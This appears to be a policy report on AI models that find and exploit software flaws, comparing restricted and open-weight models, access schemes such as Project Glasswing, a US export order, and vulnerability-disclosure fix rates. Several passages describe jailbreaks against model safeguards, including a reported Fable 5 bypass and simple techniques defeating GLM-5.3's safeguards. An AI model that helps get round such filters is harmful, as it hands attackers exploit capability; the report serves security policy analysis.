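A lag in months doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. CAISI's four-month figure for GLM-5.2 means that GLM-5.2 had caught up with a model from February. Mythos Preview already existed when GLM-5.2 came out, and it scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2.

The problem is worst when progress comes in jumps. The best closed score on Epoch AI's index rose from 157 in March to 165 in April. An open-weight model scoring 158 and another scoring 164 would have nearly the same lag, although the second would be much more capable. When progress is slow, a small error in a score can instead change the lag by months.

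The lag also doesn't account for price. AISI estimated that, at listed prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Opus model. On the short tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, they cost $6.12 and $15.17 per task, respectively. Someone with a fixed budget could make about twice as many attempts with the open-weight model, which partly makes up for a lower success rate.

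### GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview

GLM-5.3 provides the best evidence so far of how long restricting a model delays the spread of its abilities. Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026, a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and planned to release the weights two weeks later. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on some tests but not on others.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison | Tester |
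|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% | Z.ai |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | Lower than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Z.ai |
| Complete exploits for browser-engine flaws | 12% of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 14% | Anthropic |
| Index of hacking ability | 160 | Mythos Preview: 165 | Epoch AI |

*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored higher on CyberGym than Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June. By that test alone, the lag was at most two months. But CyberGym tests only known flaws, and GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, had trained it specifically on vulnerability tasks. The model did worse than Western ones on other security and coding benchmarks, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Axios reports that it trailed both Fable 5, another Anthropic model, and GPT-5.6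 Sol on ExploitBench.

Z.ai's ExploitBench score of 54.4% is hard to compare with the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, because the scores come from different testers and CAISI ran its own version of the benchmark. The gap of a few points is therefore weak evidence that the models are nearly equal. Even two official reports from the same month give different ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2, 21.4% and 24%.

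Anthropic's comparison is more useful because one tester ran both models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is good at building complete exploits without human help. They also found its safeguards weak. Lbath and colleagues give success rates of 12% for GLM-5.3 and 14% for Mythos Preview. If Anthropic made 410 attempts with each model, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.6 percentage points in GLM-5.3's favour to 6.6 in Mythos Preview's. The models could be equally good, or Mythos Preview could be moderately better.

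Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the dangers of a free rival, but the result also makes Anthropic's own restricted model look less exceptional. A more important limitation is that the test used known flaws in one kind of software, so it measured how well the models exploit flaws but not how well they find new ones.

On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.3 scores five points below Mythos Preview and eleven below the best closed models of October. The index draws on a wider range of tests, but Mantell and Stewart warn that some models' scores come from only a few. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in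 controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Some evidence also comes from real software. Z.ai reports 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. SC Media describes 1,097 of them as medium to high severity, while Axios describes more than 1,000 as high or critical. Researchers from two universities and several Chinese security companies took part, and Axios credits the findings to Z.ai's GLM models in general, so the total doesn't show what GLM-5.3 can do alone. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox.

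The evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits after four to five months. Nobody has shown that it is as good at finding new flaws in code that experts have examined for years. In the review by Lbath and colleagues, only Mythos Preview reached expert precision on such code.

Z.ai also improved its model quickly. GLM-5.3 came out only two months after GLM-5.2 and uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench as GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). A developer can therefore shorten the lag considerably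 without building a new base model.

### From a measured lag to a policy

Lbath and colleagues conclude that restricting the best models delays the spread of their abilities by only months, and that defenders should assume attackers have those abilities. A commentator in Lawfare goes further, calling keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle", and wants governments to put less effort into mandatory guardrails and export bans and more into securing computer systems.

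The delay is still useful when the lag is short, though a short lag is a good reason to prepare. If a developer reports a flaw on the day it announces its model, and the maintainer takes the full 90 days to release a fix, a four-month lag leaves users about 30 days to install it before a comparable open-weight model appears. That is enough time to protect many people, though large organisations can take much longer. If the developer reports the flaw later, users have less time or none. By 2 November, about two months after the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

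Planning around a single lag figure is risky because a model can catch up in one skill and not in another. CAISI pools scores on the assumption that a higher-scoring model is more likely to succeed at every task, but its own results don't always fit that assumption. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, by 57.2% to 40.7%, but lost on difficult capture-the-flag tasks, by 65.6% to 70.5%. A developer deciding how long to hold back a model that finds unknown flaws needs to know the lag in that skill, which most published estimates don't measure.

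Future lags may also differ from past ones. In July, AISI warned that its estimate of 4 to 7 months didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The December result showed that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI released in October, performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5 had in June. The July estimate would therefore have been right for Mythos 5. But this is only one case, and neither model finished AISI's hardest network.

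The lag depends on business and political decisions as well as technical progress. The leading open-weight models in these estimates all came from three Chinese companies: Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. If these companies stopped publishing their weights, the measured lag would grow even while their private models improved. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models, which could also affect how soon people can get them.

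All these estimates compare publicly known models. A government or a criminal group could have a better model or harness than anyone has published. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June could have trained it further on hacking tasks, as Z.ai did, and kept the result private. This would take money and expertise, but not a new base model. AISI also thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. A maintainer with a severe unfixed flaw therefore can't count on the full four months before an attacker can find it.

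## Deciding who gets a model before general release

A developer whose model can find unknown flaws has five main options. It can release the model to everyone, block requests for help with hacking, admit users who pass a check, restrict the model to chosen partners, or delay the release. Companies used all five in 2026, often in combination.

| Option | Who can use the model's hacking skills | Example |
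|---|---|---|
| Release to all | Anyone | GLM-5.2, June 2026 |
| Filtered release | Anyone, for requests that the filters allow | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
| Vetted access | People and organisations that pass a check | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began with a February 2026 model |
| Partners only | Organisations that the developer chooses | Project Glasswing, April 2026 |
| Delay | Selected testers, until a set date | GLM-5.3, August 2026 |

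GLM-5.2 is the simplest case. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* reports that Z.ai published the weights in June under a licence that lets anyone use and change them, with no regional limits. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July, three weeks after the model became free to download.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders early access to Mythos Preview. The eleven outside launch partners were the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company set aside as much as $100 million to cover these organisations' use of the model, and donated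 $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. The partners were to use the model for defence, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry.

According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic had announced by 9 June that it was adding roughly 150 organisations. Anthropic didn't publish their names, but several announced their own membership, including the telecoms company BT, the Japanese manufacturer Hitachi and the industrial security company Dragos.

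In its May update, Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model and perhaps causing severe harm. It also expected other developers to build similar models soon, and wanted the organisations that run the most important software to start fixing it before then.

### Access for vetted users

OpenAI lets defenders apply for access through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026. According to a summary on daily.dev, individuals verify their identity, companies can request access for a whole team, and advanced security researchers have an invitation-only tier. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for people who find and fix flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

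By late June, OpenAI had a dedicated security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and had just made it more permissive. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that the model beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

Vetting users can give many more defenders access than a list of partners can. But an identity check doesn't show what a user intends to do, so a dishonest employee of a real security company could pass it. The check mainly helps by making misuse easier to trace and letting the developer cut off a known person or company.

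Anthropic runs a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards. When it began in the spring, it covered models that were already public.

### One model in two versions

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions at the same price. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had filters against misuse in hacking and some other areas. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed, and Anthropic offered it first to Glasswing members as an upgrade from Mythos Preview.

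Only 18 days earlier, Anthropic had written that nobody's safeguards were strong enough to release such a model publicly. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the safeguards it was now relying on. Anthropic staff, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable's filters. None had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking help. Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and study jailbreak attempts.

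The company expected someone to find a universal jailbreak for the filters eventually. It hoped to make such a jailbreak hard to develop and to detect it quickly. Many users complained that the filters also blocked legitimate work.

Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement but widened access to the less restricted version. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.1 as limited to a small set of vetted organisations. The company then let security teams apply, through verification programmes, to use advanced hacking capabilities on that model and several others. Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is available to vetted organisations through the same programmes. Anthropic's scheme began with partners the company chose, and it has become more like OpenAI's now that teams can apply.

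### The US order of June 2026

On Friday 12 June, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer that day, but its other models stayed available.

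The government didn't publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes. But a US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg, according to *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and Reuters saw a copy.

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that, under the letter's terms, Anthropic would need a licence to export the models or to give a foreign national access to them within the United States, and would face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. The department relied on a 2018 law on exports of emerging technologies and, according to one expert, had never used that power.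 Other experts doubted that the law applied, since customers use these models remotely and export rules don't cover remote access.

Anthropic believed that the order was a response to a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. It said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. If Anthropic's description is right, the case shows how hard it is to filter such requests, because an honest maintainer would make the same one.

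On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 vetted US organisations, many of them Glasswing members, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. The government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic made three promises in return for a more stable relationship with the government. It would let federal authorities test its models before release, assign research teams to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had already tested and approved Fable 5 before its June release. If so, testing alone did not prevent the dispute, and the jailbreak scale may be more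 useful than the promise of testing.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and promised to open its weights about two weeks later, after more security tests and stronger safeguards. Until then, selected partners tested its most sensitive functions. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quote Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, who believed that no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay releasing weights.

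The restriction was designed to be temporary, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts it with the lasting registration rules at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users, but once the weights are public, it can enforce that rule only on its own service.

Two weeks is long enough to test a model's safeguards, but most maintainers need longer to fix the flaws the model has found. According to noze, Z.ai's public ledger listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects on 18 August, ten days before the planned release. Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them, or about 2%, and the other 2,383 were still under embargo. Some of those may already have had fixes, since an embargo can continue after a fix is ready.

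News reports disagree on whether 1,097 of these flaws were of "medium to high" or "high and critical" severity. Z.ai's page for the model gives no flaw counts. SemiAnalysis traces the "medium to high" description to Z.ai's launch post. *Китайская GLM-5.3 против Claude Mythos 5* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the ledger divides the same total into 107 critical and 990 high-severity flaws. The ledger is the better source because it rates the flaws separately and the two numbers add up to 1,097. However, Z.ai or its partners gave these ratings, and maintainers often rate flaws lower than finders do.

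The security company Clouditera submitted 1,364 of the findings (56%), and groups at Tsinghua and Nankai universities submitted 325 and 212. The flaws had been in the code for an average of 26.6 years, and the oldest dated from 1981.

### The head-start argument

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The restricted model finds flaws that other people can't yet find.
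2. Other people will soon have models that can find them.
3. Defenders with early access can fix enough of the flaws before that happens.
4. Attackers can't use the restricted model in the meantime.

The argument for giving defenders access to a model first applies only while attackers cannot yet find the same flaws but eventually will, and only to flaws that defenders can fix in that time. Restricting access gains little once attackers can find the flaws themselves, and defenders have less reason to hurry if that will never happen.

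### Can other people already find the flaws?

Some of the best evidence against the first premise comes from AISLE, the company whose tests with small models began the replication dispute. It found serious new flaws in FreeBSD and curl, two projects that Anthropic had also searched. VulnCheck reports that AISLE also discovered a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw. In June, AISLE claimed that its system was outperforming Mythos in several tests, but that claim deserves some caution because AISLE sells the system.

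Anthropic accepts in its May update that many public models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, but says that they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find.

Carlini and colleagues present strong evidence on exploits. They asked two models to write working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete exploit the next morning.

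The first premise is therefore much stronger for exploits than for discovery. In April, restricting Mythos Preview probably kept some unskilled attackers from building exploits they couldn't have built without it. The restriction did much less to stop a skilled team with public models and a good harness from finding the flaws.

### How soon do other people catch up?

The second premise has held up well. GPT-5.5 rivalled Mythos Preview on many hacking tests within weeks, though OpenAI kept the model's weights private. GLM-5.3 followed in August and roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits.

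Some critics declared the restriction a failure even earlier. SecureWorld argued in June that GLM-5.2 already performed in the same range as Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos Preview, which would mean the restriction had hardly slowed anyone. CAISI's results don't support that, since they put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which was much worse than Mythos Preview at building exploits.

By 29 September, Anthropic had written that comparable models had arrived. Fasano and colleagues report that in Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

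Glasswing members had moved on to a stronger model by then. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Anthropic's June model scored 78.0%. In a separate timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 exploit tasks in six hours and the Anthropic model completed 247. Restricted access can therefore keep defenders one model ahead for longer than the time other developers take to match a single model. This lead helps defenders find new flaws first, but it doesn't give maintainers more time to fix the flaws that the older model found.

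### Which flaws could be fixed in time?

Whether the third premise holds depends on the calendar. Users are protected from a flaw before attackers get a comparable open-weight model if

R + F + I ≤ L

where R is the number of days from the model's announcement to the report, F is the time the maintainer takes to release a fix, I is the time users take to install it, and L is the length of the head start. Z.ai planned to open GLM-5.3's weights around 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so L is 143.

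Anthropic's policy at the time gave maintainers 90 days to release a fix, then gave users about 45 days to install it before Anthropic published the details. The full process takes 135 days, which leaves eight days to spare.

| Date of report | Fix due (day 90) | Details due (day 135) | Complete by 28 August? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 6 July | 20 August | Yes |
| 15 April | 14 July | 28 August | Yes, on the last day |
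| 22 May | 20 August | 4 October | Fix only |
| 30 May | 28 August | 12 October | Fix only, on the last day |
| 30 June | 28 September | 12 November | No |

The full 135 days would end by the release of the weights only for flaws reported by 15 April. These include flaws that Anthropic had reported before the announcement, such as the one in OpenBSD, which already had a fix on 7 April. For a flaw reported after 30 May, even the maintainer's 90 days would end after the release.

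Many reports came later than that. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May and 5,087 by 2 November, so it sent more than two thirds of them after 22 May. On that date, it had yet to report 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity. It would have needed to report them all within eight days to give their maintainers the full 90 days.

Flaws reported later can still complete the process in time if maintainers fix them quickly. In May, Anthropic put the average time to fix a severe flaw at two weeks. If a fix takes 14 days and users get 45 days to install it, a flaw reported as late as 30 June can complete the process by 28 August. But the two-week average probably counts only the 75 flaws that maintainers had already fixed, out of 530 severe ones reported by then. The other 455 will have taken longer, in many cases much longer, so the average for all 530 must be higher.

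Some maintainers were already struggling with the 90-day limit. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (April 2026) that their processes were "bursting at the seams".

Installing a fix can also take much longer than 45 days. At the end of August, a large organisation that needs six months to update most of its machines would still have been installing even a fix released on 7 April.

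Companies that search their own code have the best chance of fixing flaws in time. They don't have to wait for a report, and a company that runs an online service can install the fix itself. Anthropic reports that companies using its public scanning tool with Opus 4.7 fixed more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and says they were this fast largely because they were working on their own code. The third premise is therefore plausible for many of the Glasswing partners' own systems, but much less so for open-source software, particularly where Anthropic reported the flaw in the summer.

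### Does access stay limited?

The fourth premise became harder to defend on 9 June, 63 days after the Glasswing announcement, when the release of Fable 5 gave the public access to a model of this class behind filters. If someone had found a broad jailbreak on the first day, only flaws reported by 11 March would have had their full 90 days. Anthropic had seen no jailbreak that led to a harmful result when it wrote its June statement, so this failure of the premise is hypothetical.

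Limiting the number of users also becomes harder as a programme grows. Glasswing went from about 50 members to about 200 in its first two months, and many of them are large companies where hundreds of people might have a reason to use the model. Each additional account is one more that an attacker could steal. The government feared that foreign military intelligence would get hold of the models, partly because of such weaknesses, though Reuters doesn't report any case in which this happened.

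Anthropic had already had one security failure before the April announcement, when a misconfigured website system exposed a draft blog post about Mythos, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Only a document leaked, but if the weights had leaked, Anthropic could never again have restricted who used the model.

### Small projects and the case for open access

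Even if all four premises hold, the organisations with access get the head start. Z.ai argues that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams rather than controlled by a few companies with closed models. It announced Open Source Shield, a programme that will audit selected open-source projects, help their developers fix flaws for free and give them access to Z.ai's models. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code with GLM-5.3.

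Anthropic replies that small projects benefit without having the model. It has used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and reports what it finds to their maintainers. It also funds groups that help maintainers handle reports, and it cites its public models and scanning tools.

This answers only part of the objection. A maintainer who receives a report still can't use the restricted model to check new code before releasing it, or to test whether a fix works. A small company that sells closed-source software benefits from scans of open-source code only if its product includes some of that code. The suggestion that such companies use public models is sensible, but the better those models are at finding flaws, the weaker the case that the restricted model finds what others can't.

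Z.ai's programmes don't by themselves justify publishing the weights, since a company can offer free audits and a scanning service while keeping its model private. The weights matter most to defenders whose code can't leave their machines, and to those who can't risk losing access to the model. The US order is a reason to worry about access. Fable 5's customers lost the model within hours of the order and waited 19 days to get it back, while people who downloaded GLM-5.2 four days after the order could keep using it regardless of what any government or company decided.

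Attackers get the same independence. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned three days after Z.ai's announcement that open-weight models with hacking skills close to those of the leading models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models and gains if customers distrust open ones, but AISI makes the same basic point that developers permanently give up controls when they release a model's weights. For a model at GLM-5.3's level, a longer delay would have been a reasonable compromise. Small teams could have used the scanning service in the meantime, and more maintainers would have had time to release fixes.

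### Who knows about the unfixed flaws

Restricted access also leaves a few organisations with private knowledge of thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. According to Platformer, the launch partners were to search critical open-source systems as well as their own. A partner that finds a flaw in a shared library could protect its own products immediately, while competitors outside the programme remain exposed and unaware. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so they could also profit from knowing about flaws first. There is no public evidence that any partner has abused its position, but outsiders would struggle to detect it.

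A private list of unfixed flaws is also valuable to thieves and spies. Z.ai's list is a particular concern because several companies and universities contributed to it, and any of them might keep copies of their submissions.

Anthropic's main safeguard against secrecy is its promise to publish details of a flaw within 135 days of reporting it, along with the hashes that let outsiders check the text. But the 135 days begin with the report, so the promise sets no deadline for flaws that Anthropic hasn't yet reported. The company could reduce the number of unreported flaws by reporting them faster, but some maintainers have already asked it to slow down.

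## Reporting large numbers of vulnerabilities to maintainers

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects. Anthropic's dashboard shows that maintainers had released fixes for 629 of them, or 12%. Models now find flaws much faster than people can confirm, report and fix them, and volunteers do much of the fixing.

### From a finding to a merged fix

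Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that the company finds in open-source software, and in closed-source software that it has permission to test. The full procedure has six steps before the maintainer's own work begins:

1. A reviewer reproduces the flaw and confirms that it is real.
2. The reviewer removes duplicates and checks whether a fix already exists.
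3. The reviewer rates the flaw's severity.
4. Anthropic agrees on a pace with the maintainer before sending many findings to one project.
5. Anthropic or the reviewer sends a report with evidence and, where possible, a proposed patch.
6. If nobody answers, Anthropic asks an outside coordinator to step in.

The maintainer then has to judge the report, write or correct the patch, test it and merge it into the project's code.

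Review is the slowest step on Anthropic's side. Between 22 May and 2 November, outside firms reviewed 4,476 findings, or about 27 a day, while the models added 14,947 candidates, or about 91 a day. On 2 November, about 28,400 candidates had not been reviewed by an outside firm or reported to a maintainer. At the same pace, the firms would need nearly three years to review them, even if the models found nothing more.

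One mistake in a program can cause crashes in several places, so a model may record it as several findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that 1,654 entries in Anthropic's public ledger duplicated other Anthropic findings. Someone else may also have fixed the flaw first. In September, Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that had been fixed before Anthropic reported them. Checking the newest version of the code just before reporting catches flaws that are already fixed, and matters more the longer a finding has waited.

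A useful report lets the maintainer see the problem without repeating the search. Anthropic's record of each finding includes the exact version of the code, the location of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. According to Lbath and colleagues, two bug bounty programmes, which pay people to report flaws, now require proof with each report, but nobody has measured whether this helps.

By November, maintainers had replied to 3,635 of Anthropic's reports and had not replied to the other 1,452 (29%), though some of those were only days old. From January 2027, Anthropic will aim to involve a coordinator after 15 days without a reply instead of 30. A coordinator can find the right person to contact, but the vulnerability will remain unfixed if the project has nobody free to write the fix.

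### Reports that nobody has reviewed

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that periodically scans projects that sign up and sends a model's findings to their maintainers without human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company did this because it had been able to review only about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities.

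Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes a service for established projects that matter to infrastructure and users' security. The service usually rejects new projects and copies of existing ones. Anthropic intends it for maintainers who already keep up with confirmed reports of high and critical severity. This condition is sensible because the service shifts the work of review from Anthropic to the maintainer.

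Anthropic was sending unreviewed reports to maintainers before the service existed. It had sent 1,129 by 22 May and, according to Poireault, nearly 5,000 by 8 October. The 2 November dashboard lists only 3,225, because Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. If nearly all the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger were unreviewed reports, they would explain the whole drop, and about a third of the unreviewed reports would have repeated another Anthropic finding. Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown that would confirm this.

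### How many reports lead to fixes

OpenAI has a similar programme, Patch the Planet, with the security company Trail of Bits. It is part of Project Daybreak, which OpenAI announced in June 2026. By November the programme had reported 2,118 flaws, and maintainers had fixed 506 of them.

Lbath and colleagues compared it with eight other sets of reports, some of which predate language models. OSS-Fuzz is Google's fuzzing service, and syzbot automatically tests the Linux kernel.

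| Reports | How they reach the maintainer | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | Curated | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | Curated | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Part of the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| FuzzingBrain | Curated | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | In bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
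| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | In bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

(Anthropic's dashboard puts nine more reports in the direct group and nine fewer in the reviewed group. The total is the same.)

The programmes differ in too many other ways for their fix rates to show whether maintainers fix careful reports and ignore bulk ones. Many of Project Zero's reports go to companies with paid security staff, and the projects in OSS-Fuzz chose to take part. Some fix rates count only fixes made within 90 days, while others count every fix up to a certain date, including fixes for reports sent just before it. Maintainers also fix some flaws without saying so. Anthropic uses Claude to look for these fixes and believes that it misses some.

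In May, Anthropic said that few of the vulnerabilities it had reported were fixed partly because most reports were still within their 90 days. That was reasonable then, but it explains much less now. The 1,596 reports that Coopersmith recorded on 22 May were all at least 164 days old by 2 November. Even if all 629 fixes were for these reports, 967 (61%) would still be unfixed, unless Anthropic later removed many as duplicates.

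Comparing Anthropic's two routes is more informative, because the same company's models found the flaws. Maintainers fixed the flaws in 25% of the reviewed reports and 5% of the direct ones. False reports can't easily explain the gap. About four in five direct reports would have to be false to bring the two rates level, but curl's maintainers judged 91% of the OSS Scanner reports they received to be real bugs. Severity is a better explanation, since Anthropic's May figures imply that about 76% of the reviewed reports were high or critical, compared with 16% of the direct ones. Maintainers may have fixed the worst flaws first, so the figures don't show how much the human review itself helped.

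Results from smaller programmes suggest that careful checking leads to more fixes. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a German AI search that checked each finding and attached a demonstration before reporting it. The search sent 120 reports to 15 projects, and maintainers fixed 80% of the reported vulnerabilities. Cornelißen runs the search, so this result is self-reported. The search averaged eight reports per project, close to Anthropic's 7.5, so that average doesn't explain the difference in fix rates.

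Bulk reports also had low fix rates before AI models, as syzbot's 26% shows. The models let many more finders produce reports in bulk.

### Why VulnCheck counts 217 fixes and Anthropic 629

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower number of fixes. VulnCheck took its count from Anthropic's public ledger instead of the dashboard's headline figures. Poireault gives the breakdown:

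| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

The first two rows add up to 5,083 reports, four fewer than on the dashboard. The two sources therefore nearly match on how many flaws Anthropic reported, but they differ on how many of them maintainers have fixed. Cornelißen treats the 217 as part of the 629, which would mean that 412 flaws marked only as reported already have a fix.

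A delay in publication could explain part of this. The ledger names a project only when the disclosure window closes, normally about 45 days after a fix. It may also apply the "fixed" label only then, since Garrity could count the projects behind all 202 fixed entries in September. But the dashboard already showed 421 fixes in early September, so the ledger should have shown roughly that many 45 days later, and in November it showed 217.

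Anthropic was also behind on publishing flaws, and acknowledged in mid-November that some severe ones it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished. VulnCheck suspects a software bug in the ledger as well. Anthropic has not explained the difference.

The 629 is probably closer to the truth, since Anthropic defines it as the number of reports followed by a fix. VulnCheck's own research supports this. It has traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger, though a record doesn't always mean a fix and some of the 442 may come from other Anthropic work. VulnCheck's statement that only 15 more fixes had appeared since September is misleading, because the dashboard's count rose by 208 in the same period.

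The fix rate should be measured against the number of reports, since maintainers can fix only what they know about. News coverage made the rate look lower by dividing by all 37,966 candidates, most of which no maintainer has seen. Maintainers have fixed 12% of reports according to the dashboard and 4% according to the ledger. VulnCheck's main criticism holds with either figure, because at least seven of every eight reports remain unfixed.

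### More vulnerabilities, but no change in the time to fix

Anthropic's reports are a small part of the overall increase in reported vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly number rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. The flaws also appear more serious, with 56% of those published from July to October rated high or critical, up from 46% in 2025.

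It is unclear how much of this growth comes from AI. Only 2,290 of the 2026 records, or 2.6%, name an AI system as the finder. The true share must be higher, because most records don't mention the finder's tools and 57% don't name a finder. Records from companies and projects about their own software grew 2.8 times, while those from outside researchers and bounty programmes grew 1.6 times. This difference could mean that companies are using AI to search their own code, or that they have started giving CVE numbers to bugs they used to fix quietly.

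Maintainers have not become noticeably slower or faster at fixing flaws. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' reports to software companies and gives the companies 120 days to respond. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. It reached 148 days in the latest quarter, but that figure is based on 28 cases from six weeks.

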